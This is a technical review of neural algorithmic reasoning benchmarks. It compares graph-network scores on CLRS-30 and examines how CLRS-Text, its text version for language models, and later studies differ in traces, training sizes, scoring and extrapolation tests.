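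Later in 2022, Ibarz and colleagues introduced the Triplet-GMPNN network and showed that one network could learn all 30 algorithms. Yu and colleagues list its score as 80.04%, but don't say whether that is for the shared network or for separate networks trained on each task. G-ForgetNet, a 2024 design that discards its memory of earlier steps, reached 82.89%. Huang, Peng and colleagues trained a network to rebuild the algorithm's current state from its own internal vectors in *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026). This raised the average from 83.63% to 87.11%, and hiding parts of the state during training raised it to 88.41%.

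The two highest scores come from networks that store a vector for every pair of nodes. FloydNet updates the vector for nodes i and k by looking at every node j between them, much as the Floyd–Warshall algorithm checks whether going through a third node gives a shorter route. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, used a similar layout but changed how the network chooses among the nodes in between. Half of its channels count the candidate nodes exactly, and the other half keep only the strongest one. This avoids the dilution that occurs when softmax spreads attention over all the candidates, which makes transformers fail on long inputs.

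| Year | Network | Average over 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | PGN | about 52.3% |
| 2022 | Triplet-GMPNN | 80.04% |
| 2024 | G-ForgetNet | 82.89% |
| 2026 | Reconstruction with hidden parts | 88.41% |
| 2026 | FloydNet, fixed training set | 90.13% |
| 2026 | FloydNet, unlimited training samples | 96.64% |
| 2026 | Mohsenvand, one network per task | 97.04% |
| 2026 | Mohsenvand, one network for all tasks | 97.20% |

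Mohsenvand's shared network leads FloydNet by 0.56 points. The variation between runs that Yu and colleagues report for each task implies a standard error of about 0.2 points for their average, and Mohsenvand's three seeds ranged from 97.01% to 97.34%. The lead is therefore probably not just chance variation between seeds, but it is small compared with the effect of how the networks were trained.

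### What separate datasets would have hidden

Because every group reports results on the same 30 tasks, readers can see which tasks each design works on. RANR, a 2024 network by Xu and Veličković, uses a recurrent network to combine messages. Its average of 75.78% is lower than Triplet-GMPNN's, but which of the two scores higher depends heavily on the task.

| Task | Triplet-GMPNN | RANR | G-ForgetNet | FloydNet, fixed training set |
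|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 49.1% | 93.1% | 57.5% | 99.0% |
| Quickselect (find the median) | 0.5% | 87.1% | 6.3% | 83.7% |
| Articulation points (nodes whose removal splits a graph) | 91.0% | 26.3% | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| Matrix chain order | 91.7% | 25.1% | 91.1% | 89.2% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt string matching | 19.5% | 4.5% | 12.5% | 27.4% |

A group that had built its own dataset around sorting and selection would have concluded that RANR was much better than Triplet-GMPNN, while a group working on articulation points would have concluded the opposite.

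Sharing a test also makes failures more informative. If one network fails at string matching, its design may be at fault, but four different designs failed at it, which suggests a common cause. When Yu and colleagues trained FloydNet on unlimited fresh samples with the same settings, its score on this task rose from 27.4% to 99.4%. For FloydNet, at least, the main obstacle was a shortage of training examples.

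Results on the shared test have also changed the evidence on traces. In 2022, Veličković and colleagues described traces as typically crucial for generalising out of distribution, but the network with the highest average in 2026 was trained without them.

### Training with and without traces

CLRS-30 supplies traces, but researchers can choose not to train on them, and this choice can change a score by tens of points. The four sorting algorithms, for example, give the same answer for the same list and differ only in their traces, so without traces they are one task counted four times in the average. Triplet-GMPNN, which learned from traces, scored 87.2% on insertion sort and 49.1% on heapsort. FloydNet, trained without traces, scored 100% on all four.

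Yu and colleagues trained FloydNet both ways.

| Task | With traces | Without traces |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 100.0% | 75.1% |
| Longest common subsequence | 95.7% | 86.1% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 64.2% | 96.2% |
| Binary search | 24.7% | 94.5% |

These differences do not measure the effect of traces alone. Predicting traces takes so much memory that the versions with traces had 8 layers, while those without had between 32 and 80. On nine tasks, the version with traces ran out of memory.

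FloydNet's published average of 96.64% combines scores from training with and without traces. Ten of its 30 scores come from training with traces, and in eight of those ten the version with traces did better on the test. The average without traces is 94.81%. Mohsenvand's shared network, also trained without traces, is 0.56 points ahead of the published average and 2.39 points ahead of the average without traces.

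Traces raised FloydNet's score on depth-first search at 64 nodes but lowered it on larger graphs. Yu and colleagues also trained the network on 16 nodes and tested it on random graphs of 160, where it scored 26.4% with traces and 60.6% without. I therefore don't think the perfect score at 64 nodes proves that the network learned the algorithm.

Traces can also help a network during the test. The 2022 baselines had to predict the intermediate states themselves, but the length of the correct trace determined how many rounds they ran, so they did not have to work out when to stop. Veličković and colleagues point out that a network could learn when to stop.

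### Other changes to the experiment

The amount of training data varies even more than the use of traces. The original training set has 1,000 instances per algorithm, all with 16 nodes. Mohsenvand used 80,000 at each of five sizes (4, 7, 11, 13 and 16), 400 times as many in total. Replacing the fixed training set with unlimited samples raised FloydNet's average score by 6.5 points, more than twice the improvement from Triplet-GMPNN to G-ForgetNet. A higher score on the same test can therefore come from more data, more varied sizes or a better network.

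Some researchers alter the input. In task scheduling, each task has a deadline, and larger instances have later deadlines. Mohsenvand divided the deadlines by the instance size, which CLRS-30 does not prescribe, to keep them in the same range at 16 and 64 nodes. In the shared network, the score on this task rose from 91.85% to 99.07%. The score on depth-first search rose from 73.03% to 79.62% in the same revision, which let the network run for as many rounds as the graph had nodes. Without the gain on task scheduling, the network's average would be about 0.24 points lower, at 96.96%, still ahead of FloydNet.

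In *Open-Book Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2025) let a network look up 240 solved training instances while it worked on a new test problem, which improved accuracy on most tasks. The test problems are the same, but they are easier for a network that can consult examples than for one that must rely on what it has learned, so the two kinds of score should be reported separately.

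### Larger graphs also have more links per node

Most graph tasks in CLRS-30 use random graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same chance p of a link. The average number of links per node, called the degree, is then

average degree = p · (n − 1)

If p is one half, the average degree is 7.5 in a graph of 16 nodes and 31.5 in a graph of 64. A network that fails on the larger graph may have trouble with the number of nodes, the number of neighbours or both. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) reports that Mahdavi and colleagues (2023) found that a change in degree alone lowers accuracy on some CLRS-30 algorithms, though not on breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node.

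SALSA-CLRS, which Minder and colleagues released in 2023, reduces the problem by using sparse graphs. Networks are trained on graphs of up to 16 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 1,600. Its random graphs of 800 nodes have an average degree of about 15, compared with about 400 at an edge probability of one half. It also includes other kinds of graph, such as Delaunay graphs, which connect nearby points on a plane.

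However, some tests on sparse graphs still require few steps. In SALSA-CLRS's random graphs, the average distance from the start to the farthest node rises only from 2.6 steps to 4.1 as the graphs grow from 16 nodes to 800. A network can therefore pass at 800 nodes with barely more steps of breadth-first search than in training. The Delaunay graphs are a harder test, because the same average is 17 steps at 800 nodes.

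Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi noticed that no SALSA-CLRS test set combines long distances with many links per node, so they built graphs that do, each a chain of tightly connected groups of 16 nodes. They trained a network on breadth-first search with 23 seeds, giving it each node's degree as an input, and compared its performance on these chains with its performance on mazes, which have long distances but few links per node.

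| Test graphs | Average degree | Distance to the farthest node | Seeds with every answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 2 | up to 403 steps | 23 of 23 |
| Chains of dense groups | about 15 | about 77 steps on average in the longest chains | 17 of 23 |

The six failing networks had reproduced every step of every trace in their 6,000 training graphs. On the chains, they worked correctly at first, then began marking nodes as reached before the search had got to them. Almost all the training graphs were at most five steps deep, so training had never penalised this error.

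The degree input triggered the failures in this network. Holding it at a typical value during the test fixed all six, and so did adding 200 dense graphs to the training data. On shallow random graphs of 800 nodes, average accuracy was 58% with the degree input and 100% without it. This does not contradict Mahdavi and colleagues, because breadth-first search does not need the degree input.

Such failures also had causes other than degree. The networks supplied with SALSA-CLRS do not take degree as an input, but with some seeds they made the same error after a fixed number of steps, on both sparse and dense graphs. On the benchmark's own Delaunay graphs of 1,600 nodes, one of these networks failed from step 18 onward. A researcher who varies only the number of nodes, or only the degree, would miss some of these faults.

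### Tuning to one test file

When many groups use the same test file for years, their designs can adapt to it even if nobody trains on the test problems. Trying several designs and keeping the one with the best test score is enough to cause this, and is the same selection effect as reporting the best of several runs.

Mohsenvand gives unusually detailed evidence of how much such choices can matter. One version of the results uses a different type of network for each kind of task and averages 97.98%. Some of the choices behind it, including those for depth-first search and task scheduling, were made after seeing results. When every choice follows what was written down before the experiments, the average is 94.77%. Some of the 3.2-point difference may reflect real improvements, but how much can't be measured with the same test that guided the choices.

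The 97.04% result has a milder form of the same problem. Mohsenvand scored a series of earlier designs on the official test before fixing the final one and running it on all 30 tasks. As a check, he generated a second test file with 128 new instances of 64 nodes per task. Generating the full original dataset takes only about an hour, so a new test file is quick to make, and it can hold more instances. With only 32 graphs, the standard error for one task can be almost 9 points if a network gets each graph either completely right or completely wrong.

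A new file from the same generator can show that a design suits the particular problems in the old file, but not that it suits little besides random graphs of 64 nodes. In the official test of Bellman–Ford, a shortest-path algorithm, the longest path in an answer has only 4 to 7 links. A network that can follow paths only up to some fixed length may therefore score as well as one that can follow paths of any length.

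To tell such networks apart, Mohsenvand tested versions trained on eleven tasks, with one seed each. The type of network behind the 97.20% result got 77.3% of Bellman–Ford pointers right on graphs of 256 nodes and 50.9% on chain-shaped graphs of 64 nodes, the same size as in the official test. Adding a second half that passes on only the results of exact comparisons raised these figures to up to 98.2% and 96.8%. Since the two designs differed by up to 46 points on the chain-shaped graphs, a shared test needs new instances that vary in shape as well as size.

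## CLRS-Text: how the shared test for language models works and what it first showed

CLRS-30 represents its problems as graphs, which language models cannot read directly. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind, the University of Maryland and Carnegie Mellon released CLRS-Text, a generator that writes the same thirty algorithms as text. Markeeva, McLeish and colleagues presented it at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML and described it in full in *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark*.

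### From an algorithm to a line of text

A researcher gives the generator the name of an algorithm, a size, a number of examples and a seed. The program then works in three steps:

1. It draws random inputs of that size. By default, Veličković and colleagues draw numbers evenly from between 0 and 1, and most graph tasks use random graphs. A researcher can use any other inputs that the algorithm accepts. Binary search, for example, needs a sorted list.
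2. It runs the algorithm on each input. Commands inside the code, called probes, record the input, the answer and the algorithm's state after each step.
3. A converter writes part of this record as text.

Insertion sort goes through a list from left to right and moves each item to its place among those before it. For the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the text starts with the algorithm's name and continues as follows.

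| Label | Text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| key | [5 2 4 3 1] | The list to sort |
| initial_trace | [5 2 4 3 1] | The state before the first step |
| trace | [2 5 4 3 1] | 2 has moved in front of 5 |
| | [2 4 5 3 1] | 4 has moved between 2 and 5 |
| | [2 3 4 5 1] | 3 has moved between 2 and 4 |
| pred | [1 2 3 4 5] | 1 has moved to the front, which gives the answer |

The model receives the key and the initial trace and has to write the rest. The label "pred", short for predecessor, comes from the pointers in the graph version.

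The task is slightly different in the text version because the answer is the sorted list itself. CLRS-30 has no numerical answers, but a language model that sorts has to copy numbers such as 0.561 and 0.081, which come from samples in *Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (Bounsi, Markeeva and colleagues, 2024). If it copies one digit wrongly, the list is wrong even if the order is right.

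The graph example uses Bellman–Ford, which finds the shortest path from a starting node to every other node. The table gives the length of each link, with 0 where two nodes have no link.

| | Node 0 | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Node 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Node 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Node 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Node 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 0 |

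The generator writes each row as a list in brackets and names node 0 as the start. At first every node points to itself, so the initial trace is [0 1 2 3 4]. After one step the trace is [0 0 0 3 4], because nodes 1 and 2 now point to node 0. The answer is [0 0 0 1 2], where node 3 points to node 1 and node 4 to node 2. Following the pointers back from node 4 gives its shortest path to node 0, through node 2.

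### What the printed trace leaves out

The default converter prints the history of only one variable, the one that becomes the answer. Markeeva and colleagues chose this to save space. Some algorithms store a value for every pair of nodes, so printing everything at each step would soon fill the context window, the number of tokens a model can handle at once. Gemma 2B, the model they trained, has a limit of 8,192 tokens.

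In the Bellman–Ford example, the trace leaves out the path lengths. A path to node 3 has length 1 + 2 = 3 through node 1 and 2 + 2 = 4 through node 2. The model has to choose node 1 without writing either sum. It could follow the pointers back to the start and add up the lengths of the links, but it would have to do this internally, and larger graphs can have paths with more links to add.

The gap is wider in matrix chain multiplication, where the task is to find the order of multiplying a series of matrices that takes the fewest multiplications of single numbers. For matrices of 10 × 30, 30 × 5 and 5 × 60, starting with the first two takes 4,500, while starting with the last two takes 27,000. The trace contains only the positions at which to split the chain, so the model must compare these totals without writing them down.

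For insertion sort, the text omits the graph version's markers for the item being moved and its new place, and it doesn't record the comparisons. When inserting 3, the textbook algorithm compares it with 5, then 4, then 2. Veličković and colleagues left these comparisons out of CLRS-30 because a graph network can examine every position at once, and CLRS-Text inherited the shortened trace. A language model may have more difficulty without these steps than a graph network does.

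The generator prints every state in the trace, even when a step changes nothing. If the list is already sorted, all the states are the same. Markeeva and colleagues argue that the repeated states show the model how long the algorithm needs. They also cite evidence that transformers can solve more kinds of problem when they write more intermediate tokens. However, identical lists do not show which item comes next, so the model has to count the repetitions.

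Researchers can change the converter to print more variables. They could then train one model with path lengths in the trace and another without them, on graphs small enough for both, to see how much the missing information matters.

### The argument for using textbook algorithms

Markeeva and colleagues define reasoning as a robust procedure for solving instances of a problem. They call a procedure robust if the model using it behaves consistently across varied instances, or at least expresses doubt when an input is very unlike its training data. The procedure may be approximate, and the model does not have to write it down. They argue that if robustness is what matters, researchers should test models out of distribution.

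For such tests, a program must be able to produce correct answers reliably, efficiently and for any valid range of inputs. The researchers conclude that the tasks should be polynomial-time algorithms, whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n³ for an input of size n.

Their definition fits poorly with exact match, the scoring rule they chose. A model that always made one small mistake would be consistent and approximately right but would score zero. A model that declined to answer when a list was much longer than any it had seen would also score zero.

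It makes sense to test robustness on out-of-distribution inputs, but using larger instances is only one way to do so. The first CLRS-Text experiment varied the size and kept the default kinds of input. Mohsenvand's results on chain-shaped graphs show that a network can also fail when the graph's shape changes, even at a size it otherwise handles.

Markeeva and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to find anything new to a model trained on much of the internet. They therefore propose training a model on chosen problem sizes and testing it on others. Their paper calls the training of Gemma both "pre-training" and "fine-tuning", so it is unclear whether they started from Google's released weights. If they did, some of the test sizes may not have been new to the model.

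Requiring polynomial time is convenient but stricter than necessary. The Tower of Hanoi needs exponentially many moves, yet a program can easily print the solution for 10 disks. The case for leaving out NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm, is stronger. Veličković and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that no polynomial-time sampler can represent these problems accurately unless the problem classes NP and co-NP are the same, which most theorists doubt. Because of the restriction, a high score on CLRS-Text is weak evidence of how a model would do on problems that have no standard procedure.

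A generator that stores one answer per problem can also mark correct answers wrong when a problem has several. Suppose the links in the graph above all had the same length. Node 3 would then be two links from the start through either node 1 or node 2. The generator breaks ties in favour of the node with the lower position, so a model that chose node 2 would get no credit for a correct path. A model can learn this rule from thousands of training examples, but may not learn it from two examples in a prompt. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions* (2024) accepts any answer that some run of the algorithm could produce, which is fairer for such tasks.

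### One model for all thirty algorithms

In the first experiment, Markeeva and colleagues trained one Gemma 2B model on all thirty algorithms. They generated 10,000 random prompts for each training size of each algorithm. There are 215 combinations of algorithm and size, which makes 2,150,000 prompts. This matches the number in *CLRS Text Training Datasets*, the version released on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

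They also trained a variant with randomised positions, using the method of Ruoss and colleagues. For this variant, they drew position numbers from a range of 10,000, slightly larger than the context window.

The test prompts contained no solved examples. The researchers tested each algorithm at every size that fitted in the context window, up to 64. They extracted the last list in the model's output and required it to match the correct answer exactly. They did not score the trace, so a model could make mistakes in the intermediate steps and still pass.

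They switched off tools, including code interpreters, because they wanted to measure the model itself.

For each size, they generated five test sets of 125 problems and averaged the five scores. Using newly generated problems reduces the risk that a model has memorised the answers, and averaging over five sets reduces the effect of chance. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points for one set and 2 points for the average of all five.

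The five resampled test sets show how much the score depends on the choice of test problems, but not how much it depends on the training run. The researchers describe only one model of each variant, and earlier experiments found that models trained on the same data can differ greatly on longer inputs.

Newly generated random problems can also repeat ones from the model's training data. An undirected graph with four nodes has at most ten links, even if nodes can link to themselves, so there are at most 1,024 such graphs. The 10,000 training prompts of size 4 for articulation points probably included nearly all of them. The same applies to bridges, where the task is to find the links that would split the graph if removed. A model could therefore score highly on these tasks at size 4 entirely from memory.

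### The first results

Randomised positions improved generalisation, but the benefit faded quickly beyond the largest training sizes. Markeeva and colleagues conclude that the language models barely extrapolated. They published the results as curves for each algorithm, without a table of scores, so it is hard for later studies to compare exact figures.

This experiment used only one model per variant, so on its own it is modest evidence that randomised positions help. But it agrees with the results of Ruoss and colleagues on other tasks. Bounsi and colleagues also found that the method helped on CLRS-Text, with the largest gains at a size between the training sizes.

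The researchers also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, with two solved examples in each prompt. It did worse than the trained Gemma models on every algorithm. The comparison shows how much training on the tasks can help, but it doesn't show that Gemma was better at reasoning, because Gemini had only two examples to learn the text format and the rule for ties from.

The Gemini result is now out of date. In *AlgBench* (2026), leading reasoning models including Gemini 3 Pro scored up to 92% on simpler algorithmic tasks and about 49% on harder ones such as dynamic programming. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models Through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) reports accuracy below 50% on graphs with more than 120 nodes. Both studies used their own problems, so their scores do not show how these models would do on CLRS-Text.

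Small models trained on the text format still have trouble. In *ORION*, Gokul and Meher (2026) trained transformers on eight of the algorithms at size 16, and none scored above 0.3% at size 64. But the best one scored only 20.7% at size 16, so the models failed to learn the tasks as much as they failed to extrapolate.

### Extrapolation starts at different sizes

The training sizes vary across the thirty algorithms because some produce much longer text than others. The last column of the table is 64 divided by the largest training size. This is the highest extension ratio the experiment could have measured if every problem of size 64 had fitted in the context window.

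| Largest training size | Algorithms | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Bridges | 12.8 |
| 10 | Bubble sort, heapsort, quicksort, Floyd–Warshall, Kruskal, longest common subsequence, matrix chain multiplication, optimal binary search tree | 6.4 |
| 12 | Jarvis' march | 5.3 |
| 15 | Strongly connected components | 4.3 |
| 19 | Articulation points, shortest paths in directed acyclic graphs | 3.4 |
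| 23 | Depth-first search, topological sort | 2.8 |
| 28 | Dijkstra, Prim | 2.3 |
| 31 | Insertion sort, Bellman–Ford, breadth-first search and ten others | 2.1 |

A test at size 20 is therefore interpolation for insertion sort, but it is twice the largest training size for heapsort and four times the largest for bridges. An average over all thirty algorithms at size 20 would mix these cases. Bridges has training sizes of only 4 and 5, so it has no interpolation test.

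The segment intersection task asks whether two line segments cross. The size setting has no effect on the prompt, so the model gets the same kind of problem at "size 4" and "size 64". Good results at the larger setting would not be evidence of length generalisation, and this task should not count towards an average of extrapolation scores.

Many problems of size 64 were too long to test. For a list of n numbers, the insertion sort text contains the key, the initial trace and n − 1 further lists, or n(n + 1) numbers in total. Each number takes roughly five or six tokens in the samples from Bounsi and colleagues. Gemma's tokeniser may differ, but at that rate a list of 31 numbers needs about 5,000 to 6,000 tokens, and a list of 36 to 39 reaches the limit of 8,192. On this estimate, the highest ratio the experiment could have measured for insertion sort was about 1.2.

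The size of the released test data also suggests that many combinations of algorithm and size are missing. Testing all thirty algorithms at every size from 4 to 64, with 125 problems per combination, would take 228,750 problems per set. The five sets in Hugging Face's *CLRS Text Testing Datasets* contain between 100,400 and 100,800 problems each. None of these totals is a multiple of 125, so no set can contain exactly 125 problems for every combination it covers.

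### The comparison with graph networks

Markeeva and colleagues contrast their results with those of graph networks, which they say easily generalise to four times the training size. They cite *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* (2022), in which Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues trained one network on all thirty algorithms. The two experiments use the same algorithms but differ in most other ways.

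| | Ibarz and colleagues | Markeeva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training sizes | Up to 16 | Up to between 5 and 31, depending on the algorithm |
| Largest test size | 64 | 64, or less if the text did not fit |
| Training examples | Newly generated during training | 10,000 for each algorithm and size |
| Trace | All recorded variables | One variable |
| Form of the answer | All parts at once, through a separate output module for each task | One token at a time, in the same way for every task |
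| Score | Share of the answer that is correct | Exact match |

In the text experiment, even a perfect language model could not have matched the graph network's ratio of 4 on 19 of the 30 algorithms, because the training sizes for those algorithms went up to 19 or more.

Partial credit also makes the graph networks look better. If 99% of pointers were right and errors were independent, only 53% of 64-pointer answers would be completely correct. In *SALSA-CLRS* (2023), two graph networks got nearly every node right in breadth-first search, but almost none of their answers for large graphs were completely correct. Yu and colleagues list a partial-credit score of about 80% for the network of Ibarz and colleagues, which would probably score much lower under exact match.

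The language models may still perform worse. Their accuracy fell just beyond the largest training size, which is a failure regardless of the highest measurable ratio. But the published results do not show how much the two kinds of network differ in performance.

### Does writing one token at a time cause the failure?

Markeeva and colleagues suspect that language models extrapolate poorly because they produce answers one token at a time. A graph network can predict many parts of an answer at once. Bounsi and colleagues, several of whom also worked on CLRS-Text, offer a similar explanation and add that left to right may not be the most logical order for working out an answer. The addition experiments support this, since reversing the digits made long carries easier.

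However, predicting everything at once is not enough. The MPNN baseline of Veličković and colleagues predicted all its pointers together, but it averaged only 11.83% on the four sorting tasks at size 64. Ibarz and colleagues found that on larger lists, their early networks often produced pointers that did not form a valid order. They solved this with an output module that pushes the pointers towards a valid order, so part of the graph network's success at sorting came from knowledge the researchers supplied.

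Writing one token at a time does not always prevent extrapolation either. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained a transformer to add numbers of up to 40 digits this way, and it also added 100-digit numbers.

Bounsi and colleagues trained small transformers on problems of sizes 4 to 8 and 12, then tested them on sizes 10 and 14. The ordinary transformers often wrote answers with the wrong number of elements, even on simple algorithms. A graph network cannot make this mistake when its answer has one part for each node. A language model's answer ends only when the model generates a stop signal, and it may have learned to do so at the lengths it saw in training.

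Token-by-token output is a plausible part of the explanation, but unfamiliar positions, missing intermediate values and diluted attention could also contribute. To isolate the effect of token-by-token output, researchers could train the same transformer on the same problems twice, once to write tokens in order and once to predict the whole answer together. If only the second version extrapolated, the result would strongly support Markeeva and colleagues' suspicion.

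### What the generator fixes and what it leaves open

CLRS-Text makes it much easier for two studies to use the same problems, but it does not make them run the same experiment.

| Choice | What CLRS-Text provides | What the researcher still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Thirty algorithms and a standard way to add more | Which to use, and whether one model learns them all |
| Shift | Problems at any size, with default kinds of input | Training sizes, test sizes and other kinds of input |
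| Text format | A default converter | Whether to change it, and whether to include a trace |
| Training runs | A released set of training prompts | The model, amount of data, number of seeds and choice of checkpoint |
| Scoring | Correct answers, which the first experiment compared by exact match | Whether to give partial credit or accept other valid answers |
| Pretrained models | Test problems; the first experiment did not allow tools | The model, the number of solved examples and the use of code |

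CLRS-30 leaves researchers fewer choices than CLRS-Text, because it comes with standard training and test sets. The CLRS-Text paper lists the training sizes used for Gemma, but presents the generator as a tool researchers can adapt to their needs.

Even people who worked on the benchmark have used it in different ways. Bounsi and colleagues print samples that have no trace. They also rejected exact match because it does not show how close a wrong answer is or why it is wrong. Instead, they gave credit for each correct element, but none if the answer had the wrong length. Sean McLeish, one of the benchmark's authors, trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B and released it on Hugging Face. He used 100,000 examples, less than a twentieth of the number used for Gemma, and during training he counted errors in the answers but not in the questions.

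Researchers who want comparable results can use the released training prompts and all five test sets unchanged, and report exact match separately for each algorithm and size. They would still need to train several models with different seeds.

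## What happened when other studies used shared generators

*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* offered a shared generator because results from custom datasets were hard to transfer between publications. At least three other studies have trained language models on its problems, but they differ on almost every choice the generator leaves open. Two of the three share authors with the benchmark, and only the study by Gokul and Meher is independent.

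### Three studies that used CLRS-Text

| | Bounsi and colleagues | Veličković and colleagues, on softmax | Gokul and Meher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Transformer with 70 million parameters, with and without a graph network | Gemma 2B, with and without adaptive temperature | Transformer with 11 million parameters, in four versions |
| Algorithms | 30 | 30 | 8 |
| Training sizes | 4 to 8, and 12 | Different for each algorithm | 16 |
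| Test sizes | 10, 12 and 14 | Various, if the answer fits in 2,048 tokens | 16, 32 and 64 |
| Score | Share of correct elements, or zero if the answer has the wrong length | Accuracy, following the first CLRS-Text experiment | Exact match |
| Training runs | 4 seeds | One curve for each version | 1 seed |
| Result | The graph network added over 20 points in several classes of algorithm | Adaptive temperature helped on nearly all 30 algorithms | At most 20.7% at size 16, 1.6% at 32 and 0.3% at 64 |

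### A transformer that consults a graph network

Bounsi and colleagues built TransNAR, a transformer that can draw on a graph network while it writes. It solves a problem in three steps:

1. A graph network trained on all thirty algorithms receives the graph version of the problem and computes vectors for its nodes and links.
2. The transformer reads the text version. Its tokens supply the queries for an extra attention operation, and the nodes and links supply the keys and values, so each token can collect information from the graph network.
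3. The transformer writes the answer one token at a time.

The researchers trained the graph network first, then froze it because further training could have damaged its ability to handle larger problems. The graph network helped both the transformers that started from pretrained weights and those that started from random ones.

Part of TransNAR's improvement came from giving answers with the right number of elements. It did no better than the plain transformer on binary search, minimum, quickselect and maximum subarray. All four involve finding a particular position in a list. The researchers suggest trying index hints, which had helped with addition.

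The test at size 14 is a weaker test of extrapolation than it seems, because the graph network had trained on problems of up to 16 nodes, even though the transformer had trained only up to size 12. Cai and colleagues' addition experiments had the same problem, because a related task had supplied the longer examples. TransNAR's results show that a transformer can use what a graph network has learned, but only a test above size 16 would show whether the combined model works on problems larger than either part trained on. TransNAR also needs the graph version of every problem, which a text-only model does not get.

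### Sharper attention in Gemma

Softmax has to spread its weight as the number of items grows. Adaptive temperature, which Veličković and colleagues proposed as a partial remedy, sharpens attention when it is already spread out. Each head computes its weights as usual and then measures their entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the weights. The entropy is 0 if one item has all the weight and log n if all n items share it equally. A fitted formula turns the entropy into a temperature, and the head uses it to recompute its weights. The temperature never goes above 1, so the method cannot make attention more diffuse.

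The researchers fitted the formula on their one-head model, which finds the item with the highest priority in a set. They could then switch adaptive temperature on at test time without changing the model's learned weights. Averaged over ten seeds, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384.

This did not work well on CLRS-Text. A number such as 0.561 takes up several tokens, so a head often has to attend to more than one token, but the formula was designed to pick out a single item. The researchers therefore trained Gemma 2B with adaptive temperature in every head. It did better than ordinary Gemma on nearly all of the thirty algorithms. The exceptions included heapsort, bubble sort and Kruskal's algorithm, whose texts are long. The researchers suspect that these texts were too much longer than the inputs they had used to fit the formula.

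The two models differed in only one component, so the comparison is good evidence that adaptive temperature is useful. It is weaker evidence about why adaptive temperature helps, because training with it can affect everything the model learns. The improvement might come from easier training as well as from sharper attention on long inputs.

### A pilot with eight algorithms

Gokul and Meher's method, ORION, trains small transformers to write the answer and also to predict an algorithm's intermediate states from their internal vectors. They tried it with absolute and rotary positional encodings, and trained the same two transformers without it for comparison.

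| Problem size | Absolute | Rotary | Absolute with ORION | Rotary with ORION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (training size) | 16.8% | 16.8% | 20.3% | 20.7% |
| 32 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 64 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

With 1,000 test problems, 0.3% is three correct answers, so the differences at size 64 are too small to be meaningful. At size 16, almost all the improvement came from Knuth–Morris–Pratt string matching, where ORION raised accuracy from 25% to 54%. Accuracy on the other seven algorithms changed by at most one percentage point, and it stayed at zero on two of them, activity selection and Graham scan.

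Gokul and Meher also report an out-of-distribution score of 35% for string matching, which is hard to reconcile with the table. If the eight algorithms count equally, an average of 1.6% means none can score above 12.8%, so the 35% cannot be the accuracy at size 32 or 64 alone. Gokul and Meher call the experiment a pilot and draw no strong conclusions from it, which is reasonable with one seed and such low accuracy at the training size.

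### Which results can be compared

| Comparison | Is it fair? |
|---|---|
| Versions of a model within one study | Yes, although Gokul and Meher's single seed is weak evidence |
| Ordinary Gemma 2B in the softmax study and in the first CLRS-Text experiment | Yes in principle, because the model, algorithms and protocol match |
| TransNAR and ORION | No, because they have no test size in common and use different scores |
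| TransNAR and Gemma with adaptive temperature | No, because the training sizes and scores differ, and TransNAR also receives a graph |
| ORION and Gemma with adaptive temperature | Only roughly, for single algorithms at size 16 |

The second comparison is the only one between papers that comes close to what the benchmark was meant to allow. It could show how much Gemma's accuracy varies between training runs, but the softmax study, like the first experiment, reports its results only as curves.

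Inputs of size 14 test extrapolation for every algorithm in the TransNAR experiment. Under the protocol the softmax study followed, they test it for heapsort but not for insertion sort. The studies also score answers differently. A score of 95% on 14-element lists under TransNAR's rule would be about 49% under exact match if errors were independent.

### Scoring the steps between question and answer

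In *Are Large-Language Models Graph Algorithmic Reasoners?*, Taylor, Cuturrufo and colleagues (2024) introduced MAGMA, which tests models on the intermediate steps of breadth-first search, depth-first search, Dijkstra, Floyd–Warshall and Prim. They took the graphs and traces from the CLRS-30 generator, rewrote each graph as a list of links, and turned each run into a conversation in which the model gives the algorithm's state after every step. The graphs had 5 to 15, 20 or 50 nodes.

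At each step, the model sees the correct earlier steps, even if it got them wrong. This shows which steps are hard, but it can make the last step too easy. In the paper's breadth-first search example, the last two states are identical, so a model could get the final answer by copying the previous state.

The researchers trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B either on final answers alone or on every step. Training on every step greatly improved accuracy on intermediate steps and usually improved the final answer too. The gain on intermediate steps is partly unsurprising, because the models trained only on final answers had never practised those steps and probably gave the final answer too early. Adding more of the algorithm's state to the prompts, such as the queue of nodes still to be visited, made the models less accurate.

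Breadth-first search was an exception, since training on the steps did not improve the final answer. This may be because the answer in MAGMA is easy to guess. It is only the list of nodes the search can reach, and in a random graph of 10 nodes with a 50% chance of a link between each pair, the search can reach all of them about 98% of the time. A model that always listed every node would be right almost as often. In CLRS-Text, the answer for the same algorithm is a pointer for each node, which is much harder to guess.

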